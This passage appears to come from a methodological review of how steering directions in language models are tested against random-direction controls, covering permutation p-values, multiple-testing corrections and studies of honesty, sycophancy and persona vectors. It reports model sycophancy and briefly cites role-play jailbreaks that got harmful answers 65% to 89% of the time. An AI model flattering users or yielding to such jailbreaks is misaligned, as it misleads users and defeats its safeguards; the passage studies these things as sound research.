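Under the null hypothesis, the chosen direction is one more draw from the same distribution as the B random directions. It is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 directions, so the probability that at most b of the random directions match or beat it is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

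*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using b/B as the p-value produces too many false positives, even though b/B is an unbiased estimate of the share of random directions that do as well. With 20 draws and a threshold of 5%, b/B is significant when b is 0 or 1, so the false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The error is worse with many tests. In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 get a p-value of exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple testing. Testing every layer, trait and SAE feature of a model could cause the same problem.

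*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out when the formula is exact for random relabellings. One condition is that the draws all differ from each other and from the original labelling. This hardly matters with 128 example pairs, which have 2¹²⁸ sign patterns. Five pairs have only 32, so the p-value can't fall below 1/32, or about 0.031, however many draws are made.

The number of draws limits how small the p-value can be, however large the effect is:

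| Random draws B | Smallest possible p | Smallest after Holm correction for three families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 |
| 299 | 0.0033 | 0.010 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |
| 999 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

Raj treats the percentiles as descriptive because there are only 20 directions of each kind. Even if a direction beats all 20, its rank among random directions in general remains uncertain. A direction that beats only 90% of all random directions would still beat all 20 about 12% of the time.

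The last column comes from a test with three kinds of control, such as isotropic, principal-component and sign-flipped directions. Holm's method sorts the three p-values, multiplies the smallest by 3, the next by 2 and the last by 1, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. If no random direction in any family matches the chosen one, 100 draws per family give p = 1/101 each. All three corrected values are then 3/101 ≈ 0.030, so the test cannot reach a threshold of 0.01. Luo and colleagues discovered this after a first screen with 100 draws and then used 320, which lowered the smallest possible corrected value to 3/321 ≈ 0.0093. Four of their sign-flipped directions beat the chosen one, which gave p = (1 + 4)/321 ≈ 0.0156. This missed the threshold even though Holm's method multiplied it only by 1.

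Holm's correction limits false positives when a researcher would report a win against any one of the three families. It isn't needed for the stricter claim that the chosen direction beats all three. If the direction is no better than one of the families, it can meet the stricter standard only by passing that family's test by luck. At a threshold of 0.01, that happens at most 1% of the time, whatever the results of the other two tests. For this claim alone, 100 draws per family would have been just enough, since the smallest possible p-value would be 1/101, slightly below 0.01.

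More generally, with k tests and a threshold of α, the smallest p-value must be no greater than α/k, so B must be at least k/α − 1. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* used too few resamples in an analysis unrelated to steering. It ran 1,300 tests with 10,000 random resamples each, so no p-value could fall below 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. Holm's first threshold was 0.05/1,300, or about 0.00004, so no result could have been significant, as the paper points out. Each test needed about 26,000 resamples.

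### Directions, prompts and generations

Researchers often repeat an experiment with more prompts or more training seeds. Neither can replace more random directions. Write the effect of random direction r on prompt i as

T(r, i) = μ + D_r + E_ri

where μ is the average effect of all random directions, D_r is how far this direction departs from it, and E_ri is variation between prompts. If the latter is independent across prompts, the average over n prompts has a variance of

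Var(D) + Var(E)/n

More prompts shrink only the second term. With 10,000 prompts and one random direction, researchers can measure that direction's effect very precisely, but they cannot estimate Var(D), the spread the chosen direction has to exceed.

Retraining a probe or a sparse autoencoder with five training seeds gives five versions of the chosen direction, which shows whether the method finds much the same direction each time. But even if all five versions beat the same random direction, there is still only one draw from the null distribution.

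*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) drew five isotropic directions of matched length and kept each one fixed across all prompts so that results could be compared between draws. For the original answer format, the chosen direction's standardized advantage ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 across the five, so the choice of control mattered little there. Even so, five draws can't give a rank-based p-value below 1/6. The size of the advantage suggests much stronger evidence than that, but a smaller p-value requires assuming how the effects of random directions are distributed.

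Drawing more random directions can't make up for having too few prompts. Luo and colleagues raised the number of draws to 999 in a later experiment, and noted that this allowed finer p-values but didn't make each measured effect more precise, because that precision depended on the 512 test items.

Several answers to the same prompt aren't independent, because some prompts invite flattery or malice and others don't. Suppose a model answers 40 questions ten times each, and that the results for two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 400 answers are then worth about as much as

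400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 73

independent ones. Treating them as 400 would make the standard error less than half as large as it should be. The remedy is to average the answers to each prompt first and then compare the prompt averages, with the steered and unsteered results for the same prompt as a pair. When estimating uncertainty, researchers should likewise resample whole prompts. Raj did this in the tests with free-form answers, which pooled results from four models that had all received the same prompts.

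### Tuning the random directions too

The rank argument behind the p-value fails if researchers tune the layer and strength for the chosen direction but not for the random ones. Raj's controls have this problem because they used the layer and sign selected for the chosen direction, and the length-matched ones also used its coefficient. To see how much this could matter, suppose that the effects of random directions follow a normal distribution around zero. At a fixed setting, 97.5% of them are below 1.96 standard deviations. If we use the better sign for each random direction, this cut-off rises to 2.24. If we use the best of nine layers and four strengths for each, it rises to about 3.2, assuming that the 36 settings give independent results. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the true cut-off would be lower. Many of Raj's chosen directions may well have exceeded it, but we can't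 tell how many from the published percentiles.

There are two ways to restore a fair comparison. One is to run the whole search for every random direction, choosing its layer, sign and strength on one set of questions and measuring the effect on another. The other is to compare maxima. If T_s(v) is the effect of direction v at setting s, researchers calculate

M(v) = max over s of T_s(v)

for the chosen direction and for every random one, and put these maxima into the p-value formula. For sign-flipped directions, the same flips should apply at every layer, since they stand for one relabelling of the examples. Both methods multiply the cost by the number of settings. A cheaper solution is to fix the settings in advance, for example by tuning them on a different trait.

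Searching also helps when researchers search over directions. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, proved a theorem about this for random changes to a model's weights, and they note that it applies equally to steering directions. Let a be the gradient of the behaviour score, and let each coordinate of a random push have a standard deviation of σ. For small pushes, the change in the score is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of a. If researchers draw N pushes and keep the best, the expected gain is approximately

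σ‖a‖ · √(2 log N)

The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions. In a high-dimensional space, a random push is almost perpendicular to *a*, but it is also longer because it has more coordinates, and the two effects cancel. For 100 pushes, the formula gives 3.0 standard deviations, which is higher than the exact average of 2.5 because the formula is a limit for large N.

Pushing along the best of N random directions has an average effect of zero on any behaviour whose gradient is perpendicular to a, and the typical size of that effect does not grow with N. So the best of many random directions can raise the target score and leave unrelated scores mostly unchanged, as researchers expect a meaningful direction to do.

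When all pushes have the same length, the dimension matters. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko show that for random pushes of length ρ within a subspace of dimension k that contains a, the standard deviation of the gain is ρ‖a‖/√k. In 5,120 dimensions, the best of 100 random directions would achieve on average about 3.5% of the gain of a perfectly aligned one. In an eight-dimensional subspace that contains a, it would achieve more than three-quarters. A search within a few well-chosen dimensions can therefore gain much more than a search among isotropic directions, which gains little. This linear model is incomplete, because it predicts that isotropic directions have an average effect of zero, while in Luo and colleagues' experiment they averaged about a quarter of the chosen direction's effect.

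In 14 combinations of model and task, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also searched for random weight changes that improved accuracy, then used the resulting shift in activations as a steering vector. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this vector raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, by 10.7 percentage points. The best random direction of the same length at the same layer raised it by 5.7 points. Without this control, more than half of the gain would have been wrongly credited to the search. They report that the searched vector beat the control in 9 of the 14 combinations, although their table of best gains shows it ahead in all 14. Selected SAE features likewise need controls chosen through an equally large search.

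### Could the test have succeeded?

When a chosen direction fails to beat random ones, the test may have been too weak. A positive control can help to check this by putting a direction with a well-established effect through the same procedure. Luo and colleagues used a direction that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed all their tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, another open model, so the tests were possible to pass. But switching languages is a large and obvious change, and a test that detects it could still miss a subtler trait.

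Planted directions show how strong an effect has to be. Luo and colleagues measured the gradient of the anti-sycophancy score in Qwen3-14B, scaled it to a unit vector g, and combined it with a random unit vector n perpendicular to it:

v(t) = t·g + √(1 − t²)·n

The cosine between v(t) and g equals t, so the researchers know how closely each planted direction aligns with the behaviour. They made four versions at each level of t and matched them on KL divergence. The average effect rose from 1.70 at t = 0.02 to 3.94 at t = 0.15 and 4.27 at t = 0.20. A level counted as detected if at least three of its four versions exceeded the 95th percentile of all three control families, with 100 draws in each. Only t = 0.20 met this condition.

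The real anti-sycophancy direction had a cosine of 0.154 with the gradient, and by this rule a planted direction about as well aligned would have gone undetected. The experiment's sensitivity depends on the controls, however. Against isotropic directions alone, whose largest effect in 320 draws was 2.78, a planted direction with t of only 0.05 to 0.07 would have ranked first.

Requiring several tests to succeed together makes failure even more likely. Luo and colleagues required both a high average effect and a good result among the least affected items, each against three control families, for six tests in total. If six independent tests each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all six would succeed only 26% of the time. The actual tests are related, so this figure is only a rough guide. Luo and colleagues also didn't use planted directions to check the tests on the least affected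 items.

A failed test therefore doesn't show that the chosen direction and random ones are equally good. To show that, researchers would have to say in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, for example two percentage points, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Drawing more random directions won't always turn a failure into a success, nor should it. If 2% of random directions truly do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value will settle near 0.02 however many are drawn.

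### One random direction in the story experiment

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* tested steering by having OLMo-3.1-32B write 100 stories under each of four conditions: no steering, a push along the chosen direction, a push against it, and a push along one random direction perpendicular to it. All three pushes had the same length, a multiple of the standard deviation of the readings along the chosen direction. The outcome was the share of a story's events labelled SOCIAL, meaning those that changed relationships between characters.

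Each story contained about nine events, but the researchers were careful to calculate one score per story and compare stories that had the same random seed. This gave them 100 pairs for each comparison, instead of the 900 or so they would have had by counting each event separately. All the stories came from a single prompt, "Write a long story", so the results may not carry over to other prompts.

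The random direction caused a drop of 6.58 percentage points at a strength of 16 (95% confidence interval 1.92 to 11.16) and 7.81 points at a strength of 32 (2.66 to 12.85). Its effect at lower strengths can be calculated from the published comparisons by subtracting the chosen direction's advantage over the random one from the chosen direction's effect relative to no steering. This gives +1.6, −2.0, −2.8 and −3.1 points at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. These smaller changes could be due to chance, but the effect seems to grow with strength.

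The random direction may have lowered the SOCIAL share because any strong push makes stories less social, in which case subtracting its effect as a baseline is right. Or this particular direction might happen to lower the share while others would raise it. A second random direction could then have shifted the baseline by ten points or more. The confidence intervals can't distinguish between these explanations, because they describe variation between stories. Pushing the other way along the same random direction would have helped, because a second fall in the share would have suggested general disruption and a rise would have suggested an effect specific to that direction.

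At a strength of 32, steering upwards along the chosen direction raised the share by 26.07 points and steering downwards lowered it by 32.70, compared with no steering. General disruption alone would be unlikely to do both, so this is good evidence that the direction matters. But it doesn't show how many random directions would do as well. Beating one random direction gives p = 1/2 by rank alone.

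The pushes were equal in length but apparently disturbed the model by different amounts. At a strength of 32, upward steering produced five degenerate stories and seven with no events, while the random direction produced neither. The researchers didn't match KL divergence. Their choice of model also introduced some selection, because they first tried OLMo and Gemma with 30 stories per condition and continued with OLMo, where steering had worked. The main experiment reused those 30 seeds.

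A stronger test was possible with the same number of stories. The experiment used 2,400, spread over four conditions and six strengths. Testing at a single strength would have allowed 24 stories each for the chosen direction and 99 random ones. Each direction's estimate would have been about twice as uncertain, but the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.01.

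## Honesty and sycophancy tested by steering

One of the first attempts to steer a language model towards honesty already included a random direction. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked with LLaMA-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. They steered attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, because only some heads seemed to carry information about truth. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, and added this vector to the output of each:

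α · σ · θ

θ is a unit direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α is the strength. A model can avoid every falsehood by answering "I have no comment", so the main score is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness.

| Direction | Score | KL divergence from the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
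| Difference in means | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues tuned the strength for each direction separately, including the random one, which is fairer than reusing the chosen direction's setting. But the difference in means disturbed the model about 13 times as much as the random direction did. For small pushes, disturbance grows with the square of the strength, so a random push would need to be about 3.7 times as strong to match it. If the random direction's gain of 0.7 points grew in proportion to strength, it would reach about 2.6 points, still far below the 11.8 points gained with the difference in means. Unequal disturbance therefore probably doesn't explain the win. The paper gives only one figure for random directions and no spread, so we can't tell how unusual the win is.

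The probe's own direction, which best separates true from false answers, gained only 4.3 points. So a direction that detects truth well can be much less useful for changing what the model writes. The same intervention also raised accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points, but those tests had no random direction for comparison. Li and colleagues stress that TruthfulQA covers only one aspect of truth, so their result supports a direction for avoiding common misconceptions rather than one for honesty in general.

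### An anti-sycophancy direction against 960 random ones

Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B much more strictly. They scored how strongly the model preferred the less sycophantic of two answers, and measured how far each direction moved this score on 128 items. All directions had the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. The chosen direction raised the score by 4.23 on average.

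| Random directions (320 of each) | 95th percentile of their effects | Draws that beat the chosen direction | Corrected p-value | Passed at 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0093 | Yes |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0093 | Yes |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | No |

The direction also had to avoid making the model much more sycophantic on some items. To test this, Luo and colleagues compared the seventh-smallest of its 128 effects, roughly the 5th percentile, with the same figure for the random directions. For the chosen direction, this figure was −1.5, so steering made the model noticeably more sycophantic on at least seven items. The direction failed the test against all three families, with corrected p-values of 0.97, 0.87 and 0.79.

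Undoing the Holm correction gives p-values of 0.97 for isotropic directions, 0.44 for principal components and 0.26 for sign-flipped directions. Nearly all isotropic directions therefore did less harm to their worst items than the chosen direction did. A direction that barely moves any item can't do much harm, so this result is only limited evidence against the chosen direction, but it does mean that the chosen direction's effect was uneven. The overall verdict was negative because Luo and colleagues had decided in advance that all six tests must succeed.

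Pushing the model in exactly the opposite direction lowered the score by 3.90. Isotropic directions raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the chosen direction's effect. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so any part of the effect that reverses with the push cancels out in this average. The remaining 1.12 must come from something that opposite pushes have in common, such as a mild disruption that weakens the model's tendency to agree. For the chosen direction, this common part is only (4.23 − 3.90)/2, or about 0.17, so general disturbance accounts for far less than a quarter of its effect, and nearly all of the effect depends on which way the push points.

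### How much resemblance is enough

Luo and colleagues then compared the effect of each of the 960 random directions with its cosine to the chosen one.

| Average cosine with the chosen direction | Number of directions | Effect, as a share of the chosen direction's |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 73% |
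| 0.49 | 63 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 97% |

Resemblance to the chosen direction matters, since among sign-flipped directions, cosine with the chosen one and effect had a rank correlation of 0.94. But directions with a cosine of 0.3, which share only 9% of their squared length with the chosen direction, still had almost three-quarters of the effect.

Matching on KL divergence may explain much of this. Suppose that a direction has a cosine of t with the chosen one and that the rest of it has no effect on sycophancy. Let q be the KL divergence that this rest causes, relative to the chosen direction at equal length. If the two parts don't interact, the formula for small pushes gives the direction this share of the chosen direction's effect:

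t / √(t² + (1 − t²)q)

With q = 0.1, the share is 71% for a cosine of 0.3 and 87% for a cosine of 0.49, close to the measured 73% and 85%. If the rest of the direction hardly disturbs the model, the push must be longer to reach the required KL divergence, and the extra length restores most of the useful part. At equal length, the same calculation gives only 30% for a cosine of 0.3. The value of q is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the general effect of random pushes, but it suggests that the flat top of the profile comes partly from matching by KL divergence.

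The chosen direction beats directions that are almost perpendicular to it, but many that resemble it only moderately do nearly as well. This suggests that it is one of many directions that work against sycophancy, rather than the only one. The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues calculated the profile after seeing the main results.

### Other directions that reduce sycophancy

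Some directions that barely resemble a sycophancy vector can also reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) built a difference-in-means vector for sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs and subtracted it in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They tested it on 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion, and compared it with ten random isotropic directions of equal length.

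In Gemma, the vector lowered the log-odds of the agreeing answer by 0.88, while random directions lowered them by 0.22 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The vector clearly beat the random directions, with an effect about four standard deviations larger than their average. In Qwen, the vector lowered the log-odds by 1.97, but random directions lowered them by 1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.83. If the random directions' effects follow a normal distribution, about one in seven would do as well as the vector. The comparison also favoured the vector because Kelkar and colleagues picked the strength at which it differed most from the random average, although they picked it mostly using other questions.

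Steering in random directions doesn't reduce sycophancy in every model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that three random directions raised a judge's sycophancy rating of SmolLM3-3B by an average of 4.0 points out of 100 on 20 prompts. The standard error was 2.6, so the true average change could well be zero.

Kelkar and colleagues also steered with ready-made vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. These vectors were not built from examples of sycophancy, and their cosines with the sycophancy vector were below 0.17 in absolute value. On average, they still had 68% of its effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. In Qwen, the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors, so part of the effect may come from steering strongly in any direction. In Gemma, the gap was 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations.

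The role vectors' small overlap with the sycophancy vector can't explain why they reduced sycophancy in Gemma, because where they overlapped at all, they pointed slightly towards sycophancy. Gemma must therefore have several nearly unrelated directions that make it agree less, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction governing sycophancy.

### Directions that passed

Luo and colleagues used the direction for continuing English text in French as a positive control. In Qwen3-14B, it passed all six tests by a wide margin. It raised the score by 12.5 on average, and the 26th-smallest of its effects on 512 items was 7.17. It also passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the average increase was 1.23 and the 26th-smallest effect was 0.53.

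A direction for detoxification (making text less toxic) passed the tests in DeepSeek, with an average effect of 2.65. It failed in Qwen, where its average effect was 1.12 and its 26th-smallest effect was −0.29. So a direction for a trait subtler than a change of language can pass, but passing in one model doesn't guarantee passing in another.

The three passes depend on exchangeability. Luo and colleagues tested whether they would hold if this assumption were slightly wrong, using a sensitivity limit of Γ = 1.10. In such analyses, Γ usually limits the odds of one order of a pair over the other, so 1.10 would allow one order a probability of up to 52.4% instead of 50%. None of the passes held. Even the very large French effect in Qwen failed, so this conservative check may be too strict to separate good directions from bad ones.

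### New facts, correct users and human raters

A direction for honesty should work on facts that researchers did not use to build it. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, using 512 examples to build directions and 1,024 to test them. They again drew 320 random directions per family and matched KL divergence.

In Qwen3-14B, steering along the chosen direction moved the score towards the correct answer by 0.37, and steering the opposite way moved it away by 0.90, but the model did not choose the correct answer significantly more often. About 18% of sign-flipped directions did at least as well on the score. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 79% did, and the chosen direction passed neither the score test nor the accuracy test. In Gemma-3-27B, the chosen direction lowered the score by 0.13 and steering the opposite way also lowered it, as one would expect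 if both mainly disrupted the model. No model passed all the specificity tests.

It is also not enough for the model to resist users who are wrong, since it may contradict everybody. Luo and colleagues therefore took 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and wrote two prompts for each, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They reused the Qwen and DeepSeek directions and scored the model's preference for the correct answer both by comparing complete response choices and by comparing continuations of the text.

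When the user was wrong, steering raised the score in both models on both measures. When the user was correct, it raised the score only for Qwen on complete choices, by 3.06. In the other three cases the score fell by 0.13 to 0.29, more than the 0.10 that Luo and colleagues had allowed. One would expect this pattern from a direction that makes the model contradict the user. If they had tested only wrong users, as many sycophancy evaluations do, all four results would have looked like successes.

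Even in the one good result, steering had little effect on Qwen's choices. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.1% when the user was wrong, a difference of one fact, and stayed at 98.4% when the user was correct. The corrected p-values for the comparisons with random directions were 0.009 for isotropic directions, 0.050 for principal components and 0.081 for sign-flipped directions, so the chosen direction beat only the isotropic ones at the 0.01 threshold.

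Geometric evidence points to the same confusion between sycophancy and agreement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compared a model's activations when it agreed with false claims and when it agreed with true ones. The main rank-10 subspaces of the two groups had a similarity of 0.153. Random splits of the pooled cases gave a higher average similarity of 0.317 (standard deviation 0.021 over 500 splits), so the two kinds of agreement are clearly distinguishable. But the steering direction had 31.4% of its squared length in the subspace for sycophantic agreement and 33.4% in the one for factual agreement, so pushing along it is likely to affect both.

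Luo and colleagues also had three people rate freely written answers to the 64 facts. With steering, DeepSeek gave the correct fact in 11 more cases when the user was wrong and in two more when the user was right. Qwen gave it in one more case when the user was wrong and showed no change when the user was right. By this measure, the direction worked in DeepSeek but not in Qwen, the reverse of the result for complete choices. The raters agreed almost perfectly, so the difference is unlikely to come from the ratings. However, the answers were short because nearly all reached the 64-token limit.

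The human ratings support efficacy in DeepSeek, but they don't settle specificity because the human test compared steered answers with unsteered ones. For the full set of random directions, Luo and colleagues relied on an automatic judge, whose agreement with the human raters averaged an F1 score of 0.56 out of 1, below the 0.80 they had required. According to this judge, the chosen direction led to good answers in 77.3% of cases in Qwen and 85.9% in DeepSeek. The median random direction did slightly better in both models, with 81.2% in Qwen and 89% to 91% in DeepSeek. The judge is too unreliable to show that random directions were better, but these results give no sign that the chosen direction was better either.

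### The meaning of an answer or its letter

Many experiments on honesty and sycophancy use multiple-choice questions. If the desired answer always has the same letter in the examples, the direction may simply favour that letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested this with NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. NormBank covers social norms rather than honesty, but the researchers used the same difference-in-means method.

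They built directions from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. Suppose A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. A direction meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" should favour A over B if it encodes the meaning, but should still favour C over A if it encodes the letters.

With the original letters, steering changed the score by 4.63 more than the average of five isotropic directions of equal length, across four models. After the reassignment in the example, the effect on the original letters was 3.00 and the effect on the meanings was −0.33. The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect in all five possible reassignments, ranging from 3.00 to 4.13, while the meaning effect ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

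The researchers also located this effect within the directions. For each model, they found a subspace of rank 4 to 16 where small pushes most influence the choice between letters. This subspace contained 15.4% of the directions' squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remaining 84.6% produced 1.0%. Ten random directions inside the same subspace, matched to the covariance of the activations and to the length of the chosen directions' part, had about 4% of that part's effect. The chosen directions therefore beat a fairly demanding random control, but mostly at picking letters. A comparison with random directions can't show that the advantage comes from picking letters, because the random directions don't favour the letter.

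The pattern has exceptions. When the researchers also changed the order of the options and used X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 as labels, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter. On Social Chemistry 101, where the answers are bad, ok and good, the average effect was larger for the meaning than for the letter under all five reassignments. On MNLI, a test of logical relations between sentences, the letter effect was larger on average, though again not in Qwen. The researchers also tried a version of inference-time intervention on NormBank. In the three models where it worked, it also followed the letters, with effects of 6.26 to 7.34 for the letters and −3.05 to 1.71 for the meanings.

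One remedy is to build a direction under each of the six letter assignments and average them. This made the meaning effect larger than the letter effect in three of the four models, and the two were nearly equal in Mistral. The averaged directions had a smaller effect than the original ones with the original letters (1.26 instead of 4.62), but a larger effect when the model had to answer in words (3.91 instead of 2.85). Another remedy is to test every question with the options in both orders, as Kelkar and colleagues did, so that a preference for one letter cancels out. Luo and colleagues did not balance their "No" and "Yes" pairs in this way.

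Multiple-choice tests can also miss a real effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested published sycophancy directions in two Llama 2 models. Steering towards sycophancy lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48, a slight shift away from the sycophantic answers. In free text, three AI judges rated steered answers 1.11 points more sycophantic than unsteered ones on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.75). The judges' ratings closely followed human ones. Most of the increase came from the 7B model (1.74 points), and the interval for the 13B model included zero. The two tests used different steering strengths, and the free-text test doesn't show whether random directions would have had a similar effect, because it compared steered answers only with unsteered ones.

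### Steering for honesty that reduced it

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, steering for honesty often had the opposite effect. The researchers built difference-in-means directions in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B from 20 pairs about common misconceptions. An honest answer should correct the misconception, so they compared the probability of an answer starting with a word such as "Actually" to that of an opposite start. By this measure, the direction pointed the wrong way in all three models.

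To find out why, they projected the direction onto two subspaces of rank 15. One contained the sharpest directions, along which the output is most sensitive to a push, and the other contained the flattest ones they could find. At the three layers they tested, the sharp part went the wrong way on 53% to 96% of inputs in Qwen, 99% to 100% in Llama and 76% to 88% in Mistral. At the best layer, the flat part went the wrong way on 50% of inputs in Qwen, 25% in Llama and 59% in Mistral.

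The control was random subspaces of the same rank. Steering with these moved honesty and three other behaviours the wrong way on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions. The flat part did better than the random control in 11 of 12 combinations of model and behaviour. Since the chance level here is not 50%, a rate of 59% in Mistral may be better than random, and the sharp part is not unusually harmful wherever its rate lies between 60% and 86%. The random rates may be high partly because the measure, as published, is the difference between two probabilities under steering, without subtracting the difference before steering. A model that rarely starts with "Actually" can therefore score as going the wrong way whatever effect steering has.

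The results for free text don't depend on that measure. The researchers removed the sharp part of the honesty direction, which made up only 1% to 5% of its squared length, and had each model write 200 answers per condition. In all ten conditions, a classifier rated these answers as more honest than answers steered with the original direction, by 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But removing the sharp part mostly reduced the damage from steering. In the Llama layer where they varied the number of removed dimensions, the best version scored 0.765, the same as with no steering.

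Reversing the direction made the answers less honest than the original direction did in six of the ten conditions, so a wrong sign alone doesn't explain the problem. For these models and examples, the results don't support calling either the direction or its opposite an honesty direction.

Twenty pairs may be too few to find such a direction. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that separates cases where a model gives up a correct answer under pressure from cases where it keeps it. In a pilot with 52 conversations from Qwen2.5-1.5B, their direction had an AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation), but this fell to 0.53 on held-out questions. With more data, the best held-out results were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B, against thresholds of 0.57 and 0.58 from shuffled labels. The same procedure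 detected perfectly whether the user had pushed back at all. They had decided to try an intervention only if the direction reached 0.70, so they never ran one.

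## Personas and character traits tested by steering

Researchers usually have a judge, often another language model, rate how evil, rude or in character a text is, because they can't check a persona against the facts as they can an honest answer. Even a random direction may change these ratings consistently, so the result of a random control depends heavily on the judge's criteria.

### Four persona vectors against random and shuffled ones

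Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the most direct test. They steered OLMo-3-7B with vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at five checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). As controls, they used three isotropic random directions and three vectors built from the same answers with shuffled labels at each checkpoint, all at the same layer and length as the real vectors. Wherever they could build a real vector, it raised the trait score 3 to 10 times as much as the controls. For sycophancy, the real vector raised the score by up to 42.5 points out of 100, while the controls lowered it in eight of the ten combinations of checkpoint and control type.

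The real vectors clearly did better, but with only three draws of each kind, a rank-based p-value cannot fall below 1/4. The five checkpoints add less evidence than five separate models would, because a persona vector changes only gradually from one checkpoint to the next.

The shuffled vectors were probably also easier to beat than sign-flipped directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues shuffled the labels of single answers instead of swapping the two members of a pair, so the shuffled vectors also contain differences in topic, which make them less similar to the real one. Averaging three shuffled vectors can also hide an effect, because each is as likely to point away from the trait as towards it. For evil, the unsteered model scored only about 2 out of 100, so a shuffled vector could hardly lower the score.

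### Persona studies without random directions

In its announcement of persona vectors, Anthropic compared steered models with unsteered ones, but not with models steered along random directions. In a separate experiment, it used the vectors to rank real conversations by how much training on them should strengthen a trait, then trained models on high-ranked, low-ranked and randomly chosen conversations. The high-ranked conversations strengthened the trait more than the random ones did, so ranking by the vector works better than choosing at random. Testing whether the specific vector matters would also require ranking the conversations by random directions.

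In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates a model's default character from the others it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activation over the roles from the average activation of the default Assistant.

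Without steering, jailbreaks that told the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers much rarer, mostly because the model redirected the conversation to something harmless. Steering away from the Assistant made them slightly more common. Since the two directions had opposite effects, general disruption of the model probably doesn't explain the results.

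However, the main text reports no results for random directions. It compares the axis with the first principal component of the role vectors, which worked equally well. The two had a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model, so this comparison mainly shows that the exact method of computing the direction matters little. Random directions would have been informative because, in Qwen 3 32B, one of the same models, Kelkar and colleagues found that steering in random directions had more than half the effect of a sycophancy vector.

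Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep a model in character, with a method they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If τ is 3, the formula adds 2 units of v to an activation with a reading of 1 and leaves an activation with a reading of 4 unchanged. With τ at the 25th percentile of normal readings, capping 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

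Isotropic directions would be a weak control for capping because activations vary so little along them that raising the lowest values would hardly change anything. The second and third principal components of the role vectors would be better controls. Roles differ a lot along them, but the Assistant lies near the middle of the range instead of at one end. If capping these components also made the model safer, limiting the variation between roles might be enough to improve safety. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold through a search, so the controls would need the same search.

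### Any stable effect or a particular one

Danilov and colleagues ran the same steering test on their SAE features and their 150 isotropic directions. They used twelve prompts: four asked about the model's identity, four assigned it a role and four requested a story. They steered both ways along each direction and generated three answers per prompt each way, which gave 72 texts per direction, in six groups of twelve. A language model then looked for the most coherent change. A direction counted as having a stable effect if, in at least two groups, at least ten of the twelve texts showed that change.

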